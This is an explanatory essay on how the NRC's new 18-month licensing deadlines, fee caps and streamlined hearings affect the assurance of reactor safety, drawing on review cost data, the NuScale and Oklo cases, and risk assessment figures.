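# Nuclear licensing deadlines and the assurance of reactor safety

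## What a reactor license review establishes and what the deadlines require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors and inspects them while they run. Five commissioners head it, and a staff of engineers, scientists and lawyers does most of the reviewing. Since May 2025, under pressure from Congress and President Trump, the agency has worked to shorter schedules, generally 18 months for the safety review of a new reactor. Supporters think earlier reviews took far longer than the risk justified, while critics fear that a hurried agency will miss safety problems.

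The dispute is over whether a regulator can decide faster and still know as much about a reactor's safety. A license review produces safety assurance, which is justified confidence that a reactor is as safe as its applicant says. This is distinct from safety itself, because a reactor can be safe even if nobody checks it, but then nobody has good reason to believe that it is. For the same reason, a few years without an accident after a quick approval are little evidence that the review was sound.

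### The legal standard

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor must give "adequate protection" to public health and safety, which does not mean zero risk. Neither Congress nor the courts have defined the phrase precisely, and the NRC decides what it requires case by case. In practice, NRC staff presume that a reactor that complies with the agency's detailed rules gives adequate protection.

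A second phrase, "reasonable assurance", sets how certain the staff must be that a reactor is safe enough before the NRC issues a license. Either the required level of safety or the required certainty could weaken without a change to the statute.

The NRC's mission statement used to contain the phrases "reasonable assurance" and "adequate protection". *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2025), a set of reform proposals from Idaho National Laboratory, prints the old statement beside its 2025 replacement, which refers to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology through efficient licensing. The rewording did not change the legal test. The 2024 law that prompted the new statement still refers, in a passage on inspections, to the Commission's "standard of reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

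### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor of a new type. Its central safety claim is that the core will stay cool for three days after a total loss of power, with no pump running and no operator touching anything. (The company is invented; the steps are the NRC's.)

The company files an application with the analysis behind the claim. NRC staff begin with an acceptance review, in which they check whether the application is complete enough to examine but do not yet judge whether the cooling works. If the application is complete enough, they docket it, and the time allowed for the review usually runs from then.

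Staff specialists then work through the analysis. Where they doubt it or cannot follow it, they send a request for additional information, a formal question that the applicant must answer. They might ask for the test data behind a computer model, or what would happen if one valve stuck. The applicant may reply with a document, run a new experiment or change the design, and so accounts for part of the elapsed time. When the staff have their answers, they write the safety evaluation, which gives their findings, with reasons, on whether the application meets each safety rule.

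The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a statutory panel of outside experts, also examines those findings and advises the commissioners on the hazards of the proposed reactor. A rule that the NRC announced in November 2026 narrows the panel's work to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to the release *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The panel would presumably still review the hypothetical reactor, since its cooling is new, but it might not review a tenth copy.

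Meanwhile, other staff study how the plant would affect its surroundings, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires, and publish an environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment. This review has its own rules, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting them (Patel 2026, *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*).

The NRC holds two kinds of hearings. A neighbor or an advocacy group can contest the application by raising a specific objection, called a contention. If the NRC admits it, both sides argue it before the agency's judges. These hearings used to start only after the staff had finished their technical review. Under an October 2026 rule, they will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits a contention, according to the Newsroom America release *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*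 (2026). Even when nobody objects, the Atomic Energy Act requires a "mandatory hearing" on a new reactor, in which the Commission checks whether the staff did their job. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings from May 15, 2026. After the hearings, the Commission decides whether to issue the license.

How much a decision establishes depends on the license. Under the older of two routes, the company first applies for a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and later for an operating license based on the final design. The NRC may grant the construction permit while safety questions remain open, but only if it has reasonable assurance that the company will settle them before construction ends and that the finished plant can run without undue risk to the public. The invented company could therefore hold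 a construction permit before finishing its cooling tests.

On the newer route, a combined license covers both building and operating a reactor. The design must be far more complete when the company applies, and the company must still pass specified tests before loading fuel. A design certification approves a standard design independent of any site, so later applicants can refer to it and the staff need not examine it again. The NRC's schedules allow 18 months for each of these four reviews, although a construction permit settles much less than a combined license.

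### What the speed mandates require

A speed mandate is a rule from Congress or the President that requires a regulator to decide applications within a set time. Three affect new reactors. The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* of 2019 required the NRC to publish milestone schedules for its reviews and to report delays. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 (*118th Congress Public Law 67*) tightened the reporting requirements and created an expedited procedure for some combined licenses. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directs the NRC to replace its "nonbinding" schedules with fixed deadlines.

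| Speed mandate | Time allowed | Clock starts | Clock ends | If time runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 act: milestone schedules, as the NRC revised them in May 2025 | 18 months for a new reactor, 12 for a license renewal | End of the acceptance review | Final safety evaluation | Notice to the commissioners within 30 days; report to Congress if the evaluation is 90 days late |
| ADVANCE Act: expedited combined license | 18 months for the safety and environmental reviews, 24 for hearings, 25 for the decision | Docketing | Final decision | The same notice and report |
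| Executive Order 14300: fixed deadlines, which still need an NRC rule | 18 months for a new reactor, 12 for continued operation of an existing one | "First required step in the regulatory process" | Final decision | The NRC stops charging the applicant and continues the review |

These mandates are less binding than the word "deadline" implies. The order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its rules. On December 1, the NRC's *Generic Schedules* still left fixed deadlines for final decisions to "a future rulemaking". The NRC had added the order's 12- and 18-month figures to its milestone schedules on the day Trump signed it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General called that change an interim step in *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). For most new reactors, the 18 months in force are a target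 for the safety evaluation, and if the NRC misses it, the agency explains the delay to Congress. The ADVANCE Act's expedited procedure also covers the final decision, but its deadlines apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The end point matters because Congress and the President allow different amounts of time for the same work. Congress's expedited procedure is limited to designs that are certified or closely resemble one the NRC has licensed, on sites at or next to a present or former commercial reactor. It allows seven months after the safety evaluation for hearings and a decision. Executive Order 14300 covers a new reactor "of any type", and its 18-month deadline includes the hearings and the decision. An unfamiliar design on a new site would therefore get less time than Congress allowed for a familiar design on a familiar site. To meet the order's deadline, the NRC would have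 to finish the safety evaluation well before month 18 or hold the hearings while the evaluation is under way.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the rule that sets the agency's charges, counts the deadline from the NRC's acceptance of a complete application. Some companies and other commenters had urged the NRC to interpret the order's "first required step" as the day the company files, but the agency rejected that reading. The deadline therefore doesn't cover the time a company spends in talks with the staff before filing, or the time in the acceptance review. Anyone who compares an 18-month review with an older one has to check that both begin at the same point.

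Under the order, only "applicant failure" may stop the clock. The fee rule defines this as action or inaction that meets three conditions: a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled it, the NRC did not cause it, and it will bring substantial delay or a significant increase in work. The rule's example is a company's own request for a pause. If a test of the invented reactor's cooling revealed an effect that no diligent engineer would have foreseen, that would not be applicant failure on a plain reading of the definition. The clock would keep running, even though this is the case in which reviewers would learn the most from extra time.

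None of the three mandates makes approval automatic when a deadline passes. The order enforces its deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can collect. The NRC bills applicants $337 an hour, or $154 for developers of advanced reactors, and since October 1, 2026 it has capped the total for each application. It calculates the cap from the staff hours it expects to need, plus contract costs, and sets a lower cap if the application appears simple. If a review exceeds its cap through no fault of the applicant, the staff continue the review and the NRC cannot pass the extra cost to applicants or licensees. Once fixed deadlines exist, billing will also stop at the deadline, even if the total is below the cap.

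A cap therefore limits effort rather than elapsed time, and a difficult review could reach its cap before its deadline. A thousand staff hours beyond the cap would leave the NRC $337,000 short at the full rate, a small amount against its yearly budget of $971.5 million. Individual reviewers probably feel less pressure from the lost revenue than from managers who watch the total. Some commenters on the fee rule predicted that staff would avoid work that might break a cap. The NRC replied that caps would push staff to find the safety-significant issues early. Both claims were still predictions at the start of December 2026, when the caps were two months old.

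One clause of the order requires the new rules to let any "reasonably diligent applicant" get through licensing "successfully" before the deadline. This is hard to reconcile with the legal standard, because a diligent company can still submit a flawed design. The order also preserves existing law, so the NRC can still refuse a license. But a reviewer with an unanswered question about cooling in month 17 will know that the schedule favors approval.

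### Two errors, and three ways to become faster

A reviewer can approve an unsafe design or delay a safe one. An accident would expose the first error, but the second is harder to see because it results in power plants that open late or never, and in people burning other fuels in the meantime. Trump based his case for the order on the second error. In its opening section, he argued that the NRC had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the consequences of such caution, and that other sources of energy also carry risks, such as pollution. He pointed out that companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. Delaying safe reactors is a real error, but that count does not isolate the effect of licensing, since construction costs and demand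 for electricity also changed.

Suppose 100 companies apply for a license and 10 of their designs hide a serious flaw. A careful review catches nine of the ten, so the NRC approves 91 designs, of which one, or about 1.1 percent, is flawed. A hurried review catches seven, so the NRC approves 93 designs, of which three, or about 3.2 percent, are flawed. Both reviews approve the same 90 sound designs, and those reactors reach the grid sooner after the hurried review. But the hurried review gives less assurance of safety, because its approval is weaker evidence that a reactor is safe, even if none of the flawed reactors has an accident for decades.

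An agency can become faster by cutting waste, so that it still catches nine flaws but in fewer months. One plausible example is the ADVANCE Act's requirement that the NRC reuse, where practicable, information it already holds when a company wants to build at an already licensed site. Running hearings alongside the staff review may be another, provided the judges still see the evidence they need.

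Less checking is different because the agency drops or cuts back a step that was catching problems. The limits on ACRS review could have this effect. So could the order's instruction that the NRC not revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already addressed in testing a design, depending on how well that department examined them.

Lowering the standard changes what counts as a flaw. If four of the ten flawed designs break only a rule that the NRC has since repealed, reviewers will knowingly pass those four, and they will be correct under the new rules. Whether the public is worse off depends on whether the old rule protected anyone. Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits on the ground that they did not protect anyone, at least at very low doses. Burdick and colleagues propose that the NRC license advanced reactors under a section of the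 Atomic Energy Act that calls for the "minimal amount" of regulation, and in a heading they call this the "lower" standard.

A reform's description often doesn't show whether it cuts waste, reduces checking or lowers the standard. Skipping ACRS review of applications that repeat an approved design cuts waste if the committee never finds anything in them, but it reduces checking if the committee finds a serious flaw in one of every twenty. The NRC said in its release on contested hearings that the new rule leaves the standards for a license unchanged. That may well be true, but it rules out only a lower standard, because an agency can keep every requirement and still check less carefully whether a reactor meets them.

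## Measuring how long reviews took and what they cost

The case for speed mandates begins with the claim that NRC reviews took too long and cost too much. Some of the most useful figures on those reviews are in the NRC's (2015) reply to Senator James Inhofe, who questioned in March 2015 whether the agency had grown too large for its workload. *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, converts the costs of design certifications to 2017 dollars and counts the questions that NRC staff asked each applicant.

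| Design | Application | Outcome | Years | Cost in 2017 dollars | Staff questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABWR | 1987 | Certified 1997 | 9.6 | $32.1 million | 2,317 |
| System 80+ | 1989 | Certified 1997 | 8.2 | $24.1 million | 532 |
| AP600 | 1992 | Certified 1999 | 7.5 | $41.0 million | 5,005 |
| AP1000, with amendment | 2002 | Certified 2011 | 8.4 | $55.4 million | 7,022 |
| ESBWR | 2005 | Certified 2014 | 9.1 | $78.4 million | 7,345 |
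| US EPR | 2007 | Suspended 2015 | 7.2 | $90.6 million | 8,055 |
| US APWR | 2007 | Unfinished in April 2015 | 7.3 | $94.8 million | 9,044 (by November 2017) |

The figures support the complaint that reviews became more expensive, but not that they became slower. The five finished reviews took between 7.5 and 9.6 years, and the oldest took the longest. The Nuclear Energy Institute says costs rose more than fourfold, but its numbers give a 3.9-fold rise at most, and that comes from comparing the cheapest finished review with an unfinished one. Among finished reviews, the most expensive cost 3.3 times as much as the cheapest.

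The institute also looked at early site permits, which approve a location before a company commits to a design. The inflation-adjusted cost of reviewing one more than tripled among permits issued between 2009 and 2016, although the procedure had barely changed. That increase is harder for the NRC to explain. But some sites are more difficult to review than others, and there are too few permits to tell whether the sites or more demanding reviewers raised the cost.

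The dollar cost of a review depends on both the staff hours and the hourly rate. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), which the agency compiled to help applicants budget, gives staff hours for completed reviews, excluding any talks before the application. The last three columns below convert the average hours to dollars. The first of these uses $290 an hour, a little under the $317 that the NRC charged in fiscal 2024. The other two use the current full rate and the current rate for advanced reactors.

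| Type of review | Fewest hours | Most hours | Average hours | At $290 | At $337 | At $154 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design certification (6 reviews) | 108,000 | 257,104 | 179,395 | $52 million | $60 million | $28 million |
| Combined license (8 sites) | 44,269 | 178,160 | 89,261 | $26 million | $30 million | $14 million |
| Early site permit (6 reviews) | 14,626 | 64,940 | 29,104 | $8 million | $10 million | $4 million |

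Outside contractors added about $5 million to the average combined license and $3 million to the average site permit.

Part of the growth in cost probably came from higher hourly rates. The most laborious certification took 2.4 times as many staff hours as the least laborious, a smaller gap than the factor of 3.3 for cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not name its six certifications, so they can be matched only loosely with the institute's five finished ones. The hourly rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to any particular review. In 2026 the NRC raised its full rate from $318 to $337, mainly because fewer employees were doing the direct work over which it spreads its overhead.

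Both organizations have an interest in the result. The institute's members pay the fees, and one of the main contributors to its report worked for NuScale Power, whose design the NRC was then reviewing. The NRC has its own record to defend. Each organization's choice of which reviews to count is defensible but also suits its interest. The institute included two unfinished reviews, which are the most expensive in its table, while the NRC counted only completed ones.

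### The fees beside the cost of a reactor

GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) that designing a large reactor can take over ten years and cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including more than three years for NRC certification. By those figures, an average certification, at $52 million, accounts for roughly 3 to 5 percent of the cost but nearly a third of the time. Fees for an average combined license review, about $31 million including contractors, equal about a tenth of one percent of the more than $30 billion it cost to build the two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

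The fees were a heavier burden for NuScale, which was developing a small reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute reported that by the end of February 2018, 14 months into its review, NuScale had run up more than $28 million in fees, or about $2 million a month. The company expected to pay $55 million to $65 million for the whole review, although the NRC had forecast $40 million. Eight years of talks before the application had cost another $12 million in fees, so the expected total was $67 million to $77 million.

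In a release on Business Wire, NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and used two million labor hours to prepare the application. The expected fees would equal up to 15 percent of that sum. The company also said the first phase of the review alone took 115,000 hours, which is more than the NRC needed for the entire certification that took it the fewest hours. Taxpayers bore much of the expense of designing and licensing NuScale's plant. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power’s Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* puts federal support for that work at more than $575 million.

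The NRC argued in 2015 that its fees were a minor expense. In the post *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, Bradford, the head of the agency's advanced reactor branch, wrote that recent certifications had cost applicants $50 million to $75 million in fees. She also cited a company that had spent about $300 million on a small reactor, with slightly more than 1 percent going to the NRC. That percentage is misleading because the company had paid only for talks before its application, and the large bills come afterward. Rod Adams, the founder of a defunct reactor company, raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He wrote that developers of unfamiliar designs also have to pay to educate the regulator, and that a class for 20 NRC employees would cost $5,600 an hour.

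The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that favors new reactors, pointed out that fees can also do harm out of proportion to their size, because they are open-ended and fall due before a developer has any revenue. But waiting probably costs more. If a company has spent $500 million on a design and pays 10 percent a year for its capital, each year of delay costs it about $50 million, nearly as much as the entire review.

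### Where the clock starts and stops

Figures for the length of a review can vary widely by source, as they do for the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor. Westinghouse applied in March 2002, and the NRC certified the design in January 2006. Westinghouse later amended the design to meet new aircraft-impact requirements, and the NRC certified the amended version in December 2011. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, gives about four years for the original review and nearly nine with the amendment. The whole process took 9.8 years from the first application to the second certification. The Nuclear Energy Institute's figure of 8.4 years is 16 months shorter, probably because it leaves out the gap between the first certification and the application to amend it.

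NuScale's dates, unlike the AP1000 figures, allow the staff's safety review to be compared with the whole certification process. The NRC received the application on January 6, 2017 and accepted it on March 23, according to its *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*. The staff finished the safety evaluation in August 2020, within a 42-month schedule. But a design certification is legally a rule, and the NRC did not issue that rule until January 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

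| Design | Counting from | Counting to | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP1000 | Application, March 2002 | First certification, January 2006 | 3.8 |
| AP1000 | Application, March 2002 | Amended certification, December 2011 | 9.8 (8.4 without the gap) |
| AP1000 | Application, March 2002 | License for the Vogtle reactors, February 2012 | 9.9 |
| NuScale | Acceptance, March 2017 | Safety evaluation, August 2020 | 3.4 |
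| NuScale | Receipt of application, January 2017 | Safety evaluation, August 2020 | 3.6 |
| NuScale | Receipt of application, January 2017 | Certification rule, January 2023 | 6.0 |
| NuScale | First talks with the NRC, 2008 | Certification rule, January 2023 | About 15 |

These counts are all correct, but they measure different things. The NRC took 3.8 years to approve the AP1000 design that Westinghouse first submitted. Vogtle's owners had to wait for the amended version, so 9.9 years is closer to their experience of the system. Vogtle's own license took about 3.5 years instead of the expected 2 to 2.5, and Finan attributes much of that delay to the wait for the amended design.

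The NRC's current 18-month target covers the period from acceptance to the safety evaluation, which took 3.4 years for NuScale. Comparing 18 months with NuScale's 6 years, or with the 7.5 to 9.6 years in the Nuclear Energy Institute's table, overstates the time saved by the new schedule because those figures cover more of the process. Ending the count at the safety evaluation also makes the agency look faster, since it would have excluded the 29 months the NRC took to issue the rule after its staff finished evaluating NuScale's design.

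Pauses by applicants, by contrast, make the NRC look slower than it was. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists the US APWR at 7.3 years in one table and, with a later cutoff, at 9.9 years in another. According to a footnote, NRC staff had limited their work on it at the applicant's request. Such pauses were common. The NRC told Inhofe that companies had applied to build 26 new reactors, but that many then withdrew or asked the agency to delay or suspend its review. Several combined licenses took six to nine years, but Finan sets them aside because the applicants had slowed them down as markets changed. The institute's table doesn't include the information needed to subtract such pauses.

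### Who caused the delays

The Nuclear Energy Institute blames reviewers for much of the added cost. It argues that some asked for more detail than a safety finding required or reopened matters the agency had already approved, and it cites a roughly fourfold rise in the number of staff questions. Bradford, answering for the NRC in 2015, said that incomplete applications raise costs because staff must spend time getting the missing information. The number of questions doesn't show which side is right, since careless applicants and overzealous reviewers would both increase it.

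*Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the NRC's own study of the NuScale case, contains evidence for both sides. When NuScale applied, it had not finished designing the piping and lacked test results for a valve meant to keep the emergency cooling system from opening at the wrong moment. Tests during the review led to numerous design changes, and the staff had to examine each one. The NRC had proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days. The company asked for 60 and met that limit about 70 percent of the time on the main application.

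But the NRC also admitted that it never gave NuScale an estimate of the resources the review would need. It also said that it could not clearly link its allocation of effort to risk, that it did not catch overruns of its internal estimates early, and that it had not routinely set or managed such estimates in earlier reviews. These admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about NuScale because they went against the agency's own interest. They show that the NRC managed its costs poorly, but we can't tell from them how much of the 3.4 years a better-run review would have saved.

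The applicant looks more to blame in the case of Oklo, a California company that applied in March 2020 to build and operate a very small reactor, the Aurora, in Idaho. Most of this account comes from the NRC, which denied the application. NRC staff found large gaps in the application during the acceptance review. They still docketed it in June, under a special two-step process, and allowed five months to obtain the missing information before setting a full schedule.

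Oklo never closed two of the gaps, according to the NRC's denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022). It did not adequately explain how it had identified the worst accident that the reactor could credibly suffer. It also did not support its assertion that the Aurora needed no safety-grade equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. In December 2020 the company asked the staff to pause its review. It sent two reports on its general methods the following July and revised them in October, but the staff found them too conceptual to review. On January 6, 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo applied, the NRC (2022) denied the application but left the company free to apply again. According to the agency, the pause accounted for half the time since the review began.

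Oklo did not concede that its work was deficient. It told Power Magazine that its application was the first the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone involved had new things to learn. That may explain some of the early confusion, but not why the accident analysis, which a reviewer needs to judge a reactor's safety, was still missing after several rounds of meetings and written questions.

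The NRC's flexibility in docketing an application with gaps made its own record look worse. Under its usual practice, the staff would have left the application undocketed, generally for no more than six months, while Oklo filled the gaps. An agency with deadlines counted from docketing has a reason to insist on that practice and to be strict about what it accepts. Some of the delay would then occur before docketing and would be visible only if reviews were timed from the day of submission.

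Fee caps add a financial reason to argue over who caused a delay. In its *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported fee reform in general but opposed the caps. It predicted that the NRC and applicants would blame each other for overruns, and that the agency might reject an application because its review seemed likely to cost more than the cap.

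## Weighing the burden of review against the risk of the reactor

A long and costly review may be justified if the reactor could do enough harm. Supporters of faster licensing argue that newer designs are very unlikely to cause harm, and that the NRC continued to examine them as closely as the old ones.

### The case for lighter review

Much of their evidence comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident frequencies from the failure rates of equipment and people. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and trace which failures would have to follow before the fuel overheated. The frequencies of all these sequences add up to the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor-year of an accident that damages the core. If the containment around the reactor holds, such an accident may harm nobody outside the plant, so engineers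 separately calculate the frequency of large releases of radioactive material, which is lower.

The first row of the table below gives the NRC's goal for new designs. The conventional and NuScale figures are from *NuScale US460 Risk-Informed Performance-Based (RIPB) Design and Licensing* (Welter, 2025), a presentation by NuScale's chief engineer for testing and analysis. The other three are from *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), an exhibit in the NRC's files.

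| Reactor | Core damage frequency per year | Accidents per million reactor-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC goal for new designs | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 100 |
| Conventional reactor | About 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |
| AP1000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.5 |
| ABWR | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 |
| ESBWR | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| NuScale US460, faults inside the plant at full power | 1 in 170 million | 0.006 |
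| NuScale US460, all hazards except earthquakes | 1 in 17 million | 0.06 |

The comparison is rough, because the totals may not cover the same hazards. NuScale's lowest figure leaves out fires, floods, storms and the chance of dropping a reactor module while moving it. Adding these makes the total ten times higher. That total still leaves out earthquakes, because NuScale expressed their risk as the shaking a module could survive. The figures are also per module, so a plant with six modules could have up to six times the risk. Some old reactors also do better than the table suggests. At a 2010 meeting of the NRC's commissioners, a speaker said a few existing plants had frequencies of a few in a million, overlapping some new designs.

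Even so, the conventional reactor in the table beats the NRC's goal by a factor of ten, and the new designs beat it by factors of about 200 or more. The goal comes from a policy the Commission adopted in 1986. According to *New Reactors*, an NRC brochure on its safety policies, people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing power sources. The NRC's numerical limit is that a reactor should raise its neighbors' risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1 percent, and the same limit applies to cancer deaths. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, a reactor may add 5 in 10 million. These are goals rather than licensing rules, so meeting them does not entitle a company to a license.

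NuScale's reactor also has less equipment to examine. Welter counts fewer than 10 safety-related systems, against about 20 in a conventional plant, and the Nuclear Energy Institute put the ratio at one-third in 2018. Yet the institute concluded that reviews of safer designs had generally required at least as much detail as before, and NuScale's expected fees were similar to those for large reactors. Some of the work came from rules written for other reactors. *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, a post by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, counts 17 exemptions in a 12,000-page application. One rule, for example, bases the number of control-room operators on assumptions that fit large reactors, so a NuScale plant would need an exemption to use the number the company recommends.

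Delays in licensing reactors can prolong the burning of coal and gas. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year. By those rates, generating the same electricity from gas would cause about 22 deaths a year, and from coal about 190. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that reviews of five years or more, once common for large reactors, could keep advanced reactors from being built in meaningful numbers, and that simpler and smaller designs need reviews of one to three years.

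The benefit depends heavily on what the reactor replaces. A reactor built instead of wind or solar power saves hardly any lives. The death rates for coal and gas come from older European studies, and modern plants with better filters probably kill fewer people. Reactors achieved nuclear power's low death rate under the kind of regulation that supporters now want to lighten. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, warn against using the record of existing reactors to promote advanced ones, because both the technology and the regulation are changing.

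Supporters conclude that the NRC should match its effort to the risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) complains that regulators keep pushing new designs toward risks "orders of magnitude below the operating fleet". It proposes that the main safety analysis cover events expected at least once in 10,000 years, that backup measures cover those expected at least once in a million years, and that reviewers spend little time on anything rarer. It would also lighten the rules for a reactor whose worst design-basis accident would expose someone at the site boundary to less than 1 rem of radiation. The existing limit is 25 rem, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.

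### What a low estimate leaves unsettled

But a review is supposed to test the claim that risk is low. NRC staff accepted NuScale's risk calculation for the US460 but listed its weak points in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, a chapter of their safety evaluation. The design was incomplete, the operating procedures did not exist yet, and nobody had run such a reactor. In about 90 percent of the core damage scenarios, the emergency cooling system only partly activates. That system depends on valves unique to NuScale, and the company estimated their failure rates partly from generic data. The staff wrote that confidence in these data was limited, and that NuScale's error bands covered uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model itself, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

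If there is a 1 percent chance that the analysts overlooked a fault that makes the reactor no safer than a conventional one, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million a year to the expected core damage frequency, more than all the hazards NuScale counted combined. When a design's estimated risk is this low, most of the remaining risk may lie in what the analysts missed, and a reviewer can reduce that risk only by looking for such faults. But 1 in 10 million is still a thousand times lower than the NRC's goal, so doubts about the model are a much better reason to distrust the exact figure than to think the reactor dangerous.

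The staff also tested how much the risk estimates depended on the model's assumptions. Setting every human error rate near the pessimistic end of its range multiplied the core damage frequency by 2.8 and the frequency of large releases by 6.4. Making the passive cooling systems ten times more likely to fail changed neither frequency. The results stayed within the Commission's goals. This is reassuring, but varying the numbers in a model cannot reveal an accident that the model leaves out.

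Close review of NuScale's earlier, supposedly very safe reactor design found an easily overlooked problem worth fixing, and the next review could then be much lighter. Boron in a reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep a shut-down core from restarting. The first certification review raised concern that long passive cooling could dilute the boron around the core. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), the company then added holes and slots to mix the water, along with a supply of extra boron. The committee judged the problem solved and found that the new design met the risk goals "with significant margin". Its second review took 70 percent fewer meetings because it concentrated on what had changed.

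The AP600's containment spray system is harder to classify. Westinghouse originally designed the reactor to rely on natural processes to clear radioactive material from the air inside the containment. These were sufficient for the accidents in the design basis, but NRC staff wanted more confidence about severe accidents, and the Commission made Westinghouse add the sprays. A critic of fast licensing can say that review made the reactor safer, while the Nuclear Energy Institute could say that the NRC went beyond what adequate protection requires.

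The history of risk assessment also gives some support to both sides. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the NRC withdrew its approval of the summary of a pioneering 1975 study, which had compared reactor accidents favorably with fires and plane crashes. Later analysis nevertheless found that the study had correctly identified the type of risk behind the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Risk assessment can be a good guide to where a plant is weak even when its estimates of total risk are unreliable.

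That makes it useful for deciding where reviewers should spend their time, and for the US460 the NRC did apply its most rigorous methods to the parts most important to safety. But the ranking of those parts came partly from the same assessment that the staff were checking. The staff asked whether errors in such a low estimate could make an important part look unimportant, and NuScale replied that it had built extra margin into its cutoffs. The problem is worse for reactors cooled by gas, salt or liquid metal. Joslin and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment relies on operating data from water-cooled reactors, which analysts can't simply apply to these designs.

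One way to deal with the missing data is to ignore probability and ask how bad an accident could get. If even the worst accident would give neighbors only a tiny dose, its frequency hardly matters. The institute's proposed radiation thresholds partly follow this logic, which seems to me the most defensible basis for treating small reactors differently. Joslin and colleagues object that the worst cases now in use are too mild, because they do not assume that every safety system and the outside emergency response fail together.

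Even if everyone accepted the low figures, there would still be a choice about what to do with the extra safety. Fong and Dube (2011), in *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors*, describe how this question arose at the NRC, where both worked. An increase of 1 in a million a year in core damage frequency can count as small for an old plant, but it would triple the risk of an AP1000. Industry representatives wanted the same limits for old and new reactors. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted stricter limits for new reactors so that the public would benefit from their safer designs. The legal standard of adequate protection seems to favor the industry, since it is the same for every reactor, but the Commission has said since 1985 that it expects new designs to be safer than old ones.

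### An accident would stop other reactors

Weak review can also cause delay if it lets through a flaw that leads to an accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no new operating licenses until February 1980, and utilities with unfinished plants abandoned them or opened them late. Longstreth and colleagues compare two units at the Beaver Valley plant. The first went from construction permit to operating license in six years, before the accident. The second took 13 years, from 1974 to 1987. The accident was only one cause of these delays, since construction costs were already climbing and orders for new reactors had slowed before 1979.

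Japan idled all its reactors for a time after the Fukushima accident of 2011. If an accident shut the whole US fleet for a year and gas plants filled the gap, the death rates that supporters cite would imply about 2,200 deaths. The same rates imply about 44 deaths from a two-year delay to one large reactor. The two numbers can't be compared directly because the shutdown is far less likely than the delay, but anyone who counts the harm from delaying reactors should also count the harm from idling them after an accident.

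### How much licensing adds to the price of a plant

NRC fees are a tiny part of the cost of a large plant, but licensing can also raise costs by delaying construction. In a 2025 report, the Nuclear Energy Institute blames the NRC for some of the delay at Vogtle, citing 215 licensing actions and more than 143,000 hours of inspection. At the current full rate, those hours would cost about $48 million, or less than 0.2 percent of what the two reactors cost to build. The institute's case therefore depends on the cost of interrupting work, which is far higher during construction than during design. At 6 percent interest, a year's delay after $15 billion has been spent adds $900 million.

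It is unclear how much of Vogtle's delay was due to the NRC, because the builders had serious troubles of their own. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, midway through construction. One of the institute's examples is the redesign to meet the aircraft-impact rule, which the NRC described as protection beyond the "adequate protection" requirements. That supports the complaint that regulators ask for more than the law requires. But the cost of the redesign came from a new requirement, which a deadline for reviewers would not have removed.

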